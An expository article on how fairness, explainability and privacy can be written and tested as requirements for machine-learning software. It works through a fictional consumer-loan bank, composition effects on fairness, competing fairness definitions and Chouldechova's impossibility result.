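# Fairness, explainability and privacy as requirements for software with machine learning: how they are specified and tested, and who is responsible

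## What a quality requirement is, and what changes when part of the software is learned

In software engineering, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or how well it must do it. Fairness, explainability and privacy are mostly requirements of the second kind. People expect all three of software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, and the law increasingly requires them. But developers and testers can't work with "the system should be fair" until someone turns it into a requirement that can be tested. This is difficult for any software, and harder when the software contains a machine-learning model, because developers train the model on data instead of writing out its behaviour.

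### Functional and non-functional requirements

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements work, defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". Engineers usually sort requirements into two groups. Functional requirements describe observable behaviour, meaning the policies the software enforces and the processes it carries out. One example in SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter of a standard guide to the profession, is that a bank account's balance shall never be negative. Non-functional requirements limit how the software does its work, such as how fast and accurate it must be and what machines it must run on.

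The groups are not clearly separated. Glinz (2007) found in *On Non-Functional Requirements* that researchers had used the term "non-functional requirement" for more than twenty years without agreeing on its meaning. The literature review *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) describes current usage, in which quality requirements are the non-functional requirements that concern a quality such as performance, safety or security. Fairness, explainability and privacy are qualities, so requirements for them can be called either quality requirements or non-functional requirements.

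Under SWEBOK's test, a requirement is functional if it would still need to be stated for a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. Such a computer would make response-time requirements unnecessary, but it could still run an unfair lending policy, so fairness would still need to be stated. The test therefore classifies fairness as functional, although nearly everyone calls it nonfunctional. This disagreement seems a good reason to worry less about the label and more about whether anyone can check the requirement.

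### A consumer-loan system

Loan approval is a convenient example. *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021) names it, along with cancer detection, as a critical decision that learned software already influences. The bank described here and its figures are fictional. Someone applies online for a consumer loan, and the application passes through five parts.

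| Part | What happens there | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and money-laundering check | Software compares the applicant's details with outside records and outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 | An outside vendor, which sells the same check to other banks |
| Credit model | A model estimates the probability that the applicant will fail to repay | The bank's data scientists, who trained it on past loans and on records from a credit bureau |
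| Thresholds and business rules | The software approves applicants below 4% estimated risk, refuses those above 12%, and refers the rest to a person, along with anyone whose identity score exceeds 70 | A product manager and the bank's risk department |
| Loan officer | An employee reads the referred applications and decides | The lending department |
| Decision letter | The applicant learns the outcome and the main reasons | Compliance lawyers, who wrote the templates |

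The vendor's check also contains a learned component, and the bank can't look inside it. A financial regulator supervises the bank.

"Model" here means only the learned component, such as the one that turns an applicant's records into a probability. An ML-enabled system is the whole software system that relies on one or more such components to provide what users need from it (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026, *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*). That name is not universal, and Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, found no standard one for such software. Systems engineers also count people and procedures as parts of a system, so the loan officer is part of the lending system. The distinction between model and system matters because the credit model can meet a requirement that the system around it breaks.

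### What makes a requirement verifiable

Suppose the bank's managers want quick decisions. No system could clearly fail the requirement "The system shall be fast." A usable version might read: "When an applicant submits a complete application online, the loan system shall issue a decision within ten minutes in at least 95% of cases, measured over each calendar month and excluding applications referred to a loan officer."

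That sentence has a subject, the loan system. If the subject were the credit model instead, the bank could meet the requirement with a model that responds in milliseconds, even if applicants waited an hour for the identity check. The sentence also has a condition (a complete online application), a measure (the time from submission to decision), a threshold (ten minutes, in 95% of cases) and a context (a month of ordinary traffic, without the referred cases). Because the context excludes referred cases, the bank could meet its target by referring every slow application to an officer, and someone who read only the threshold would not notice.

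The measure and the threshold together form the acceptance criterion, which determines whether the system meets the requirement. SWEBOK says a requirement should be quantified so that anyone can clearly demonstrate whether the system complies. It adds that a quantified target is usually arbitrary, often just what a client feels justified in requesting for the price, and that a system that narrowly misses it still has value. An arbitrary target does little harm for response times, but it is more of a problem when it limits how differently a bank may treat two groups of applicants, because the bank may have to defend that limit to the people it refused.

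The remedy is to record the reason beside the number. In *System Requirements Definition*, a page of a systems-engineering handbook, Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan give the example of a coffee maker required to last at least three years. The reason they record is an expected 1,000 hours of use over that time, which is enough to cover the warranty period. They also advise engineers to set the success criteria for each test when writing the requirement. Traceability extends this practice by recording the links from a law or goal to a requirement, from the requirement to a test, and from the test to the evidence that the system passed.

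### What changes when a component is trained

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules and the computer applies them to an input. In machine learning, as Giray describes it, developers supply example inputs with the right outputs, and an algorithm searches a large set of possible programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. The bank's data scientists supply several thousand old loans, each marked as repaid or not. The trained model may well contain the equivalent of a rule about, say, applicants with two credit cards and a recent change of address, even though no one wrote such a rule.

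When part of the software is learned, the requirements no longer specify that part's individual outputs. For a cash machine, SWEBOK gives a scenario that people can agree on before anyone builds anything: if the account holds $500, the card is valid and the customer asks for $100, the machine dispenses $100 and the balance becomes $400. Nobody can write the matching scenario for the credit model, because the bank doesn't know each applicant's correct probability of default and needs the model to estimate it.

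*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) makes the argument by comparing tax software with a program that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is right or wrong, and a single wrong return for valid inputs is a bug. Captions have no such standard, and human judges may disagree about which ones are good. Credit risk falls between the two. Whether a borrower repaid is a matter of fact, but a default by a borrower with an estimated risk of 4% does not prove the estimate wrong. The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

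Developers judge a model by how often it is right over a set of cases. Kästner and colleagues note that 30% correct answers would please everyone on some hard problems, while 99% is "okay but not great" on others. An acceptance criterion for a model therefore needs a test set as well as a threshold, and the same model can pass on one set of applicants and fail on another. The system's designers must also plan for the model's mistakes. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of a textbook by Kästner, recommends treating every model as an "unreliable function" and borrows the example of a smart toaster. Better training data will reduce the number of burnt slices, but a thermal fuse keeps the kitchen from burning down. In the loan system, the business rules and the loan officer are supposed to provide this protection against the model's mistakes.

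The training data also serve as part of the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls the sample data an "inductive requirements specification", alongside the written, deductive one. But people rarely examine the data as they would a document. According to *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025), how to specify training data remains an open problem, and assumptions about where a system will operate often stay implicit in the choice of dataset. If the bank trains only on salaried customers who visited a branch, it has decided whom the model is for, and may not have noticed doing so.

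Teams that build systems on large language models have gone further in this direction. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a growing practice of encoding requirements directly as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, and testing the system against them throughout its life. If a language model drafted the bank's decision letters, a few hundred graded letters might be the closest thing the bank had to a specification.

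Most ordinary software has only an informal or partial specification, and some has none, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that for ordinary software, unlike for a learned model, engineers could in principle write a specification when needed and use it to settle which component was at fault. They add that some properties of a model, such as fairness, can be stated formally even when its correct outputs cannot. Quality requirements therefore matter more for a learned model than for a payroll program, because they are among the few precise things anyone can say in advance about what the model must do.

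### How requirements researchers came to the subject

Research on engineering such systems picked up from 2018, according to Giray's count of 141 studies. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, for about an hour each, about how they handled requirements. Two worked in research and two in industry, one of them on creditworthiness and loan losses. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making most of the decisions, including what the model should optimise, which data to use and how to assure quality. In their view, these decisions required understanding the business and its stakeholders, which is a requirements engineer's expertise.

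The interviews show why customers had left the targets to the specialists. "The customers don't understand the performance measures," one data scientist said. Another gave a standard example of how accuracy can mislead. If 10% of the entries in a dataset are errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. One interviewee counted predictive power as a functional requirement, although SWEBOK lists accuracy among the quality constraints. Both classifications are defensible for a learned component, because how often it is right is a large part of any description of what it does.

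The interviewee from finance worked under rules that most developers at the time did not face. Models of loan losses had to draw on at least five years of data, and regulators required development to follow a predefined process. The interviewee often constrained models so that people could see how inputs related to outputs. The constrained models predicted somewhat less well, but customers usually preferred them.

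Vogelsang and Borg recommended that requirements engineers specify how data are collected, in what formats and over what ranges, although one of their interviewees thought it pointless to specify requirements for data: "You could try, but it won't help." The open problem reported in 2025 suggests that both views were partly right.

Four interviews cannot show how common a practice is, but later work suggests that their findings were fairly typical. Some of the ten practitioners whom Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed did not know the term "non-functional requirement" until the researchers showed them a list of examples. In the international survey *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), project leaders and data scientists still did most of the requirements work, and requirements were most often documented in interactive notebooks, which are files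 that mix code with comments.

### Fairness, explainability and privacy as qualities of software

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. The definition includes "unjustified" because some differences are legitimate, as when a credit model distinguishes between applicants. Vogelsang and Borg described fairness as "using only logics of discrimination that are societally and legally accepted", and noted that the software-quality standard at the time did not include it. The law restricts differential treatment based on certain attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Whether a system may use such attributes also depends on context. One of the interviewees observed that sex and race might be essential inputs to a medical system, but that using them to price insurance would be illegal. How to measure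 fairness is a separate and contested question.

Explainability is a system's ability to give information that accounts for its outputs in terms people can understand. A global explanation covers how the system works in general, and an individual explanation covers one decision. The bank's regulator may want to know which factors drive the credit model overall, but a refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no, which a chart of average factor weights doesn't explain. Vogelsang and Borg complained that machine-learning researchers worked on producing explanations without asking which situations need them.

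Privacy means protecting people's control over information about them. For a learned component, Lewis and colleagues define it narrowly, as the capability to produce outputs that no one can map back to identifying information in the inputs. For the loan system, it must also cover which personal data the bank collects, for what purpose, who may see it and how long the bank keeps it. These limits are hard to keep when training a model. One of the data scientists interviewed in 2019 expected to need about 20 of 100 available attributes but could not know which 20 before building the model. He asked for consent to use them all, and the legal department then objected to the 80 he left unused. Another pointed out that when a person withdraws consent, their data is hard to remove from a finished model without retraining it.

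## Why a fair or private model does not make a fair or private system

The bank's credit model can treat two groups of applicants alike while the bank approves one group more often. In a simplified example, the bank has switched off automatic refusals and every applicant passes the identity check. The software approves applicants with an estimated risk below 4% and sends the rest to a loan officer. In both group A and group B, 40% of applicants fall below that line. The officers approve half of the remaining applications from group A and 30% of those from group B, so the bank approves 70% of group A and 58% of group B overall.

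| Share of all applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 40% | 40% |
| Referred to an officer | 60% | 60% |
| Approved by an officer | 50% of 60% = 30% | 30% of 60% = 18% |
| Approved in total | 70% | 58% |

Someone who tested only the model would find no gap, but applicants face a gap of 12 percentage points. The officers review 60% of applicants, and their approval rates differ by 20 points between groups, so they add 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. If the bank referred only 10% of applicants to them, they would add two points.

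These figures don't prove that the officers discriminate. The referred applicants in group B may on average be worse risks than those in group A, even though the rates below the 4% line are equal. The bank would have to investigate the causes before calling the difference unjustified, but it would have no reason to do so if its only fairness requirement concerned the model.

Privacy and explainability can fail in the same way. A model may reveal nothing about the past borrowers in its training data while a server log keeps every new applicant's payslips. The explanation of a model's score may be accurate, but the decision letter may give it to an applicant whom an officer refused for a different reason.

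### Five levels at which a requirement can apply

In a 2022 scoping study, Habibullah, Horkoff and Gregory Gay distinguished five parts of a machine learning system to which a quality requirement can apply. The examples below are for the fictional bank.

| Level | In the loan system | A requirement at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past loans and credit-bureau records | The data shall include at least 2,000 past loans from each group |
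| Algorithm | The procedure that learns from those records | Training shall limit how much any one borrower's record can affect the model |
| Model | The finished credit model | Equal shares of both groups shall fall below 4% estimated risk |
| Results | The scores and decisions for actual applicants | Each score shall come with the inputs that raised it most |
| Whole system | All five parts of the process, with the people in them | Final approval rates shall differ by at most five points in any quarter |

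Meeting a requirement at one level doesn't guarantee meeting it at the next. The bank could collect 2,000 loans from each group and still train a model that places far fewer members of group B below the line.

The researchers judged where each of 19 qualities could apply. They placed fairness at all five levels and explainability at every level except the training data. They judged that all 19 could apply to the whole system. They did not place privacy because they concentrated on less-studied qualities, and privacy already had 6,388 search results, far above their usual cut-off of 1,200. They made these judgements in meetings after reading titles and abstracts, and describe them as a starting point. They found explainability particularly difficult because they often disagreed about which abstracts were relevant to it.

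### Dividing a goal into duties and assumptions

No single team at the bank controls the final approval rate, so the bank cannot make one team responsible for keeping the gap under five points. Requirements engineers divide such a goal into requirements for each part of the system, and they record as assumptions any conditions the system depends on but cannot enforce.

The arithmetic of the loan example shows how the division might go. The data scientists get the duty of keeping the shares below the 4% line equal. Officers see 60% of applicants, so their own approval rates may differ by at most 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3 points, and the lending department gets that as its duty. (In practice the model would need some tolerance too, which would leave less for the officers.)

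This division assumes that officers see 60% of applicants. In a recession, more applicants would have an estimated risk above 4%, so more would be referred to officers. If the referred share rose to 80%, an 8.3-point difference between the officers' rates would produce a final gap of 6.7 points. The bank would miss its goal even though the data scientists and the officers had done what it asked.

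Other assumptions are about people's behaviour. The bank may assume that officers form their own view of a file instead of copying the model's estimate, or that members of group B don't abandon the online form more often than members of group A. The bank can encourage this behaviour but can't specify it as it specifies software, so someone has to check from time to time whether each assumption still holds.

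Dividing a system's goals among its components is difficult in practice. Habibullah's doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), reports group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies about software that perceives the road. Seventeen of them discussed how to break requirements down, including the gap between high-level requirements and the learned components. A carmaker can say what a safe vehicle must do, but it is much harder to work out from this what a pedestrian detector or its training images must be like.

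### Where practitioners put their requirements

For their 2021 study, Habibullah and Horkoff asked ten practitioners whether they saw quality requirements as applying to the model, the data or the whole system. Eight named the model, four the whole system and two the data, with more than one answer allowed. When asked about measurement, six named the model, four the system and three the data. One senior data scientist said, "I just see the non-functional requirements just for the machine learning system."

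A later survey, which ran from September 2021 to April 2022, seemed to reverse this result. Habibullah and Horkoff found that, of the 29 people who answered the same question, 21 chose the whole system, five the model and three the data. The difference seems more likely to come from the form of the question than from who answered it. The survey allowed only one answer, and someone who writes requirements at several levels would sensibly choose "whole system". One respondent objected to having to choose: "you write NFRs for all parts, not just the system as a whole." The two groups of people did differ, and many of the survey's respondents were academics, but those from industry also favoured the whole system.

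Both studies covered quality requirements in general, so they don't show where practitioners attach fairness or privacy requirements. In Habibullah's thesis, practitioners who attached requirements to the model tended to be talking about performance or robustness, and those who attached them to the system about safety, usability or integrity. The automotive interviewees named explainability, trust and comfort as qualities of the whole system, and accuracy as a quality of individual functions. This division makes sense because developers can measure accuracy with only a test set but need passengers to assess comfort.

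Survey respondents also disagreed about how much fairness and privacy matter. On a scale from 1 to 5, those in industry rated fairness 3.11 on average, academics 3.67, and people who worked in both 4.38. Their average ratings for privacy were 3.56, 3.08 and 4.25, respectively. With around ten people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. Respondents agreed more on how the levels relate, with 22 of 26 accepting that measuring one requirement can depend on another requirement set for a different part of the system.

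The thesis concludes that no single level suits every requirement and that teams should state the level for each one. In its five-step framework, teams choose and rank the qualities that matter, define each quality and decide which components it covers, resolve conflicts between qualities, decide how to measure them, and write each requirement on a template. Five practitioners commented on the framework in interviews. Their feedback is enough to improve a draft, but it doesn't show that the framework leads to better systems.

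Habibullah also divides the software more finely, separating the learned components (models, development data and training code) from the code that loads, calls and monitors a model, and from code unrelated to learning. At the bank, the 4% threshold would belong to the second group and the letter templates to the third. The breakdown covers only software and data, so it leaves out the loan officer. A team that used it as a checklist could assign a fairness requirement to every component and still miss the 12-point gap.

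The research literature focuses even more on the model. In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 studies selected from more than 81,000 search results. They found 30 quality requirements and sorted them into six classes: accuracy, efficiency, maintainability, resiliency, sustainability and usability. Accuracy appeared in 53 studies, fairness in 19, privacy in seven and explainability in six.

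The review's definitions of all three qualities concern the model, despite the review's title. Fairness is the degree to which "a model produces unbiased predictions and decision-making outcomes" across groups. Privacy is the degree to which a model and its associated data protect people's rights and comply with data protection rules. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand a model's predictions. If the bank copied these definitions into its requirements, the system that approves 70% of one group and 58% of the other could meet them.

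### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Testing each part of a system separately can miss unfairness. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that several parts can each pass a fairness test and still fail it together. In the loan example, separate tests would be enough to reveal the problem, because one part treats the groups equally and another may not.

They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For a given task, a distance D(*u*, *v*) between 0 and 1 measures how much two people *u* and *v* differ in the respects that matter. A procedure that gives each person *u* a favourable decision with probability *p*(*u*) is fair when |*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ D(*u*, *v*) for every pair.

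Suppose two people each apply to two lenders. A borrower usually needs only one loan, so what matters is whether at least one lender approves. The distance between the applicants is 0.1, and each lender independently approves the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Each lender is fair, because the difference between these probabilities does not exceed the distance. But the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the first applicant and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for the second. This difference of 0.17 exceeds the distance, so the two lenders together are unfair.

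Adding a second lender doesn't always widen the gap. With two lenders and approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the chances of at least one approval are 0.75 and 0.84, so the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento proved that adding another fair lender keeps a fair market fair if everyone already has at least an even chance of a loan and the new lender also gives everyone at least an even chance. A market of fair lenders is therefore most likely to be unfair when loans are hard to get.

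Group fairness, which compares rates between groups, can be lost when a decision is repeated. Dwork and Ilvento describe one group in which everyone has a 75% chance of approval, and another in which half the members have a 50% chance and half are certain of approval. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, the share approved at least once rises to 93.75% in the first group but only 87.5% in the second. A test of group fairness would now report a gap, although individuals' chances have moved closer together. The procedure could avoid the gap by giving everyone in the second group the same chance, but this would mean discarding useful information about them.

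These calculations assume that the two decisions are independent. If both lenders buy the same identity check, a person it wrongly flags at one lender will probably be flagged at the other, so applying to the second helps much less. Neither lender could discover this by testing only its own system.

Unfairness can also arise before anyone applies. Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising slot on a web page. The employer bids with probability 0.5 for each of two equally qualified people, a man and a woman. The seller bids with probability 0.8 for the woman and 0.2 for the man, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The woman then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the man with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Yet each advertiser may be acting fairly by the standards of its own task. A bank that advertises loans online faces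 the same competition.

If the employer tries to correct this by bidding more for women in general, it may equalise the totals for men and women while still missing mothers, whom the seller values most. The system would then pass an audit by sex. Detecting the problem would require an audit by parenthood, but the employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any. Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose an advertiser at random first and then let only that advertiser's fair procedure decide. This preserves fairness for both, but fewer advertisements get shown.

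Components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system. In the loan example, if the software automatically approved about 57% of group B and 40% of group A, and the officers behaved as before, the bank would approve 70% of each group. The system would pass the fairness test even though the model failed it. This would be a poor solution, because it leaves the officers' behaviour unexamined and the law may forbid setting a different standard for each group. But the example supports Dwork and Ilvento's conclusion that testing components separately cannot reliably show that a system is fair or that it is unfair.

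### Abstraction traps

Dwork and Ilvento's mathematics covers systems whose parts are decision procedures with known probabilities. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness research often leaves out too much before applying any mathematics. Software engineers manage complexity through abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. When those surroundings determine whether people are treated fairly, abstraction leads to five mistakes, which the paper calls traps. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) briefly defines each one.

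The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold, as when the bank tests the credit model but leaves out the officers. The portability trap is reusing a solution in a social setting it wasn't designed for. For example, a model built for salaried city customers might mislead the bank about seasonal farm workers. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is open to dispute. The bank could meet a five-point limit on the approval gap without listening to the applicants it refuses.

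The ripple effect trap is to overlook how new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Officers who once judged every application may become more suspicious when they see only the ones the software did not approve. Installing the model might then be part of the reason for their 50% and 30% approval rates, which the bank would not have predicted from earlier records. Finally, the solutionism trap is to ignore the possibility that the best solution involves no technology. The bank might close more of its gap by retraining officers than by adjusting the model.

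The paper's abstract recommends drawing the boundaries of the system to include people as well as technology. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) goes further and holds that every component, including the environment, helps create unfairness or ensure fairness. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) applies the criticism to a popular research problem, how much accuracy a model must give up to become fairer. It argues that defining fairness and accuracy as a trade-off is an instance of the framing trap, and that expecting mathematics to solve that trade-off is a form of solutionism.

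If the system includes its environment, the boundary could keep expanding until nobody could test anything. The bank can't run an acceptance test on the labour market, so it has to draw the boundary somewhere, and the assumptions it records are a reasonable way to mark it. "Officers' approval rates do not change after the model is installed" is a claim about people that the bank can check six months later. Recording assumptions won't settle what fairness means, so it is little help against the formalism trap, but it makes the framing and ripple effect traps easier to notice.

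### When a requirement on the model is enough

Practitioners have good reasons to write requirements for the model rather than the whole system. Data scientists can test a model on stored applications in minutes, repeat the test after each retraining and compare the results. One team is responsible for the test and can fix the problems it finds. Final approval rates take months to accumulate, and the mix of applicants changes in the meantime. If a gap appears between groups, the final rates don't show which part of the system caused it.

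Measuring the whole system also takes many applicants. If 500 people from each group apply in a quarter, the measured gap has a margin of error of about six points either way. The bank would notice a true gap of 12 points but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of four points from none. With 5,000 applicants per group, the margin falls to about two points. A small lender may never have enough applicants to check a strict system-level limit within a quarter, while a model test can use several years of stored applications.

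The bank can rely on the model test alone when the other parts of the system can't change the outcome by much. Suppose the bank refers only 5% of each group to officers and decides the rest automatically. Even if the officers approved every referred member of group A and nobody from group B, they would add only five percentage points to the gap. Ordinary officers would add far less. If the bank refers 60% of each group, the same worst case adds 60 points, and the model test offers almost no protection. The bank also has to count anyone whom the identity check turns away before they reach the model.

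Some privacy requirements meet this condition by design. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. If a training method satisfies it, the limit holds whatever anyone later does with the model's outputs, provided that they don't go back to the original data. A requirement on the training method can therefore be enough to protect past borrowers' training records from leaks through the model. It doesn't protect the payslips in the server log, because they weren't used in training.

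Outside such cases, a requirement on the model is useful as one of several requirements that support a system-level goal, but it can't replace that goal. The model test takes less effort, so it can run at every retraining, while the system-level test can run every quarter. If the quarterly result is bad but the model still passes its test, the bank at least knows to look for the cause elsewhere in the system.

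### Products built on a bought language model

Many companies now build products on a language model bought from a supplier. Suppose the bank uses one to summarise the referred applications, so that officers read a page instead of a whole file. The bank can't inspect the training data or the algorithm, and it can test the model only through its answers. It is therefore limited mainly to two of the five levels, the results and the whole system, which take more work to test than the others.

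The supplier may publish its own fairness tests, but relying on them risks the portability trap. A model that answers general questions about men and women evenly may still describe a gap in employment as "unstable work history" in one applicant's summary and "career break" in another's. Officers may ignore the wording, or it may change their decisions in close cases. The bank can't tell which by testing the summaries alone. It would have to give officers matched files and compare their decisions.

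Definitions written for components can also stop making sense in a system. Lewis and colleagues consider a component private if no one can trace its outputs back to an identifiable person. But a summary of a loan application is useless to a loan officer who can't tell whose it is. Privacy here depends on the system around the model: what the summary leaves out, who else can open it and whether the supplier keeps a copy.

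The buyer does control that system. Habibullah puts the code that loads, calls and monitors a model in a separate category. For a bought language model, this category includes the instructions, the documents sent with each request and the filters on the answers. Habibullah expects much of the work on requirements for machine learning to carry over to generative AI, but the thesis offers little direct evidence for this. Two of the ten open-source projects in the thesis, Open Assistant and DocsGPT, are built around language models, but the measurements concerned how easily programmers could maintain the code.

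The reference datasets and scoring rubrics described in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* suit this situation because they require only a product's outputs. The bank could keep a few hundred old applications with graded summaries and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model. The model may change even when the bank's own software does not, so the bank should also record which version it tested and check that the supplier is still running it.

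## Writing a fairness requirement that can be checked

The five-point limit on the bank's approval gap was precise, but fairness requirements usually start out much vaguer. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give the example of a loan system that must ensure applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". This can't be tested because "treated fairly" might refer to approval rates, wrongful refusals or something else. "Financial background" might include income, employment history or address, and any of these can stand in for a legally protected characteristic. The requirement also leaves out lending law. Read literally, it would even stop the bank from considering applicants' finances, which it must do to judge whether they will repay.

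Ramadan and colleagues say a fairness requirement should specify whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not use to distinguish between those people, which attributes it may justifiably use even if some groups then do worse, and which notion of fairness applies. Their example of a justified use is a rule that bars blind people from taking a driving test.

If the bank lends in the EU, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), on consumer credit, prohibits conditions for getting credit that discriminate against consumers who legally reside there. The prohibited grounds are nationality, place of residence and those listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Lenders may offer different conditions if "objective criteria" justify them, but the article doesn't list those criteria or specify which notion of fairness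 to use.

The choice of justified attributes can decide whether the bank has a gap to explain. Suppose it sorts applicants into an upper and a lower band by how much they can afford to repay. It approves 90% of both men and women in the upper band and 40% of both in the lower. If 60% of the men but only 36% of the women are in the upper band, the bank approves 70% of men and 58% of women, the same 12-point gap that the loan officers caused in the earlier example. If the bank may count a low income against applicants, it has treated men and women alike. But if women's incomes are lower because employers discriminate, many people would say the bank hasn't treated them alike.

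### Six notions of fairness

In the formulas below, *Y* is 1 for an applicant who would default and 0 for one who would repay. *R* is 1 if the bank refuses the applicant and 0 if it approves, and *G* is the applicant's group, *a* or *b*. The vertical bar means "among", so P(*R*=0 ∣ *Y*=0, *G*=*a*) is the bank's approval rate among members of group *a* who would repay.

| Notion | Formula | What the lender commits to |
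|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*R*=0 ∣ *G*=*a*) = P(*R*=0 ∣ *G*=*b*) | Approving the same share of each group |
| Equal opportunity | P(*R*=0 ∣ *Y*=0, *G*=*a*) = P(*R*=0 ∣ *Y*=0, *G*=*b*) | Giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan in each group |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(*R*=0 ∣ *Y*=1, *G*=*a*) = P(*R*=0 ∣ *Y*=1, *G*=*b*) | Also giving people who would default the same chance in each group |
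| Predictive parity | P(*Y*=1 ∣ *R*=1, *G*=*a*) = P(*Y*=1 ∣ *R*=1, *G*=*b*) | Being right equally often when it refuses members of each group |
| Individual fairness | The chances of approval for *u* and *v* differ by at most D(*u*, *v*), for every pair of applicants | Giving similar applicants similar chances |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(*R*<sub>*G*←*a*</sub>=1 ∣ *X*=*x*, *G*=*a*) = P(*R*<sub>*G*←*b*</sub>=1 ∣ *X*=*x*, *G*=*a*) | Making the decision it would have made if the same person had belonged to the other group |

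In the last formula, *X* stands for everything else the bank knows about the applicant. The subscript *G*←*b* means that the applicant's group changes to *b*, along with everything that group membership causes, such as the applicant's chance of getting a job.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy men and the same share of women, chosen at random. This can happen without bad intent if the bank has little data on women. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If a larger share of one group would default, a lender that refused exactly the future defaulters would approve the two groups at different rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a predictor can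 hardly count as discriminatory, and their criteria always permit it.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) disagree in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They imagine prejudiced employers who turn away qualified members of one group, some of whom then default on loans because they have no work. A lender that could predict defaults perfectly would refuse these people, although they would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness forbids this. A lender can meet this requirement by using only information that group membership doesn't affect, such as qualifications in this example, but it will then make some loans that it could have predicted would go bad. It also needs a causal model of how group membership affects jobs and repayment, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying one requires strong assumptions.

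*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, which depends on the distance D, so someone has to decide how similar any two applicants are. A narrower version avoids this by comparing only applicants who are identical except for protected characteristics and requiring the same decision for both. *Fairify* (2022), a method for checking neural networks, starts from this narrower definition. The narrower version is much easier to check, but a model that isn't given an applicant's sex passes automatically, even if it infers sex from other data.

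A lender can calculate approval rates from its own records, but equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never learns. It can estimate these measures from past loans, but those borrowers had already been selected from a larger group of applicants.

### Why the notions conflict

A bank might hope to satisfy all the group criteria at once, but usually it can't. Treat each refusal as a prediction of default, and take a group of *N* applicants, a share *p* of whom would default. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of future defaulters whom the bank approves, so the bank correctly refuses *pN*(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refusals that are correct, so for each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken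 refusals. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that two groups with different values of *p* can't have the same PPV, FNR and FPR. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, but 30% of group A and 50% of group B would default. (These default rates are unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple.)

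| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 210 | 350 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 90 | 150 |
| Approved, will default | 90 | 150 |
| Approved, will repay | 610 | 350 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 700 = 0.13 | 150 of 500 = 0.30 |

In both groups, the bank's refusals are right 70% of the time and catch 70% of future defaulters. Yet the bank refuses 13% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. It approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, so it also fails demographic parity.

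The bank could lower group B's false positive rate to 0.13 in two ways, each of which gives up one kind of equality to gain another. It could keep PPV at 0.7, but it would then catch only 30% of group B's future defaulters. Or it could keep catching 70% of them and refuse only 64 creditworthy applicants instead of 150. This would require a more accurate model of group B, and the bank's refusals would then be right 84% of the time in group B but only 70% in group A.

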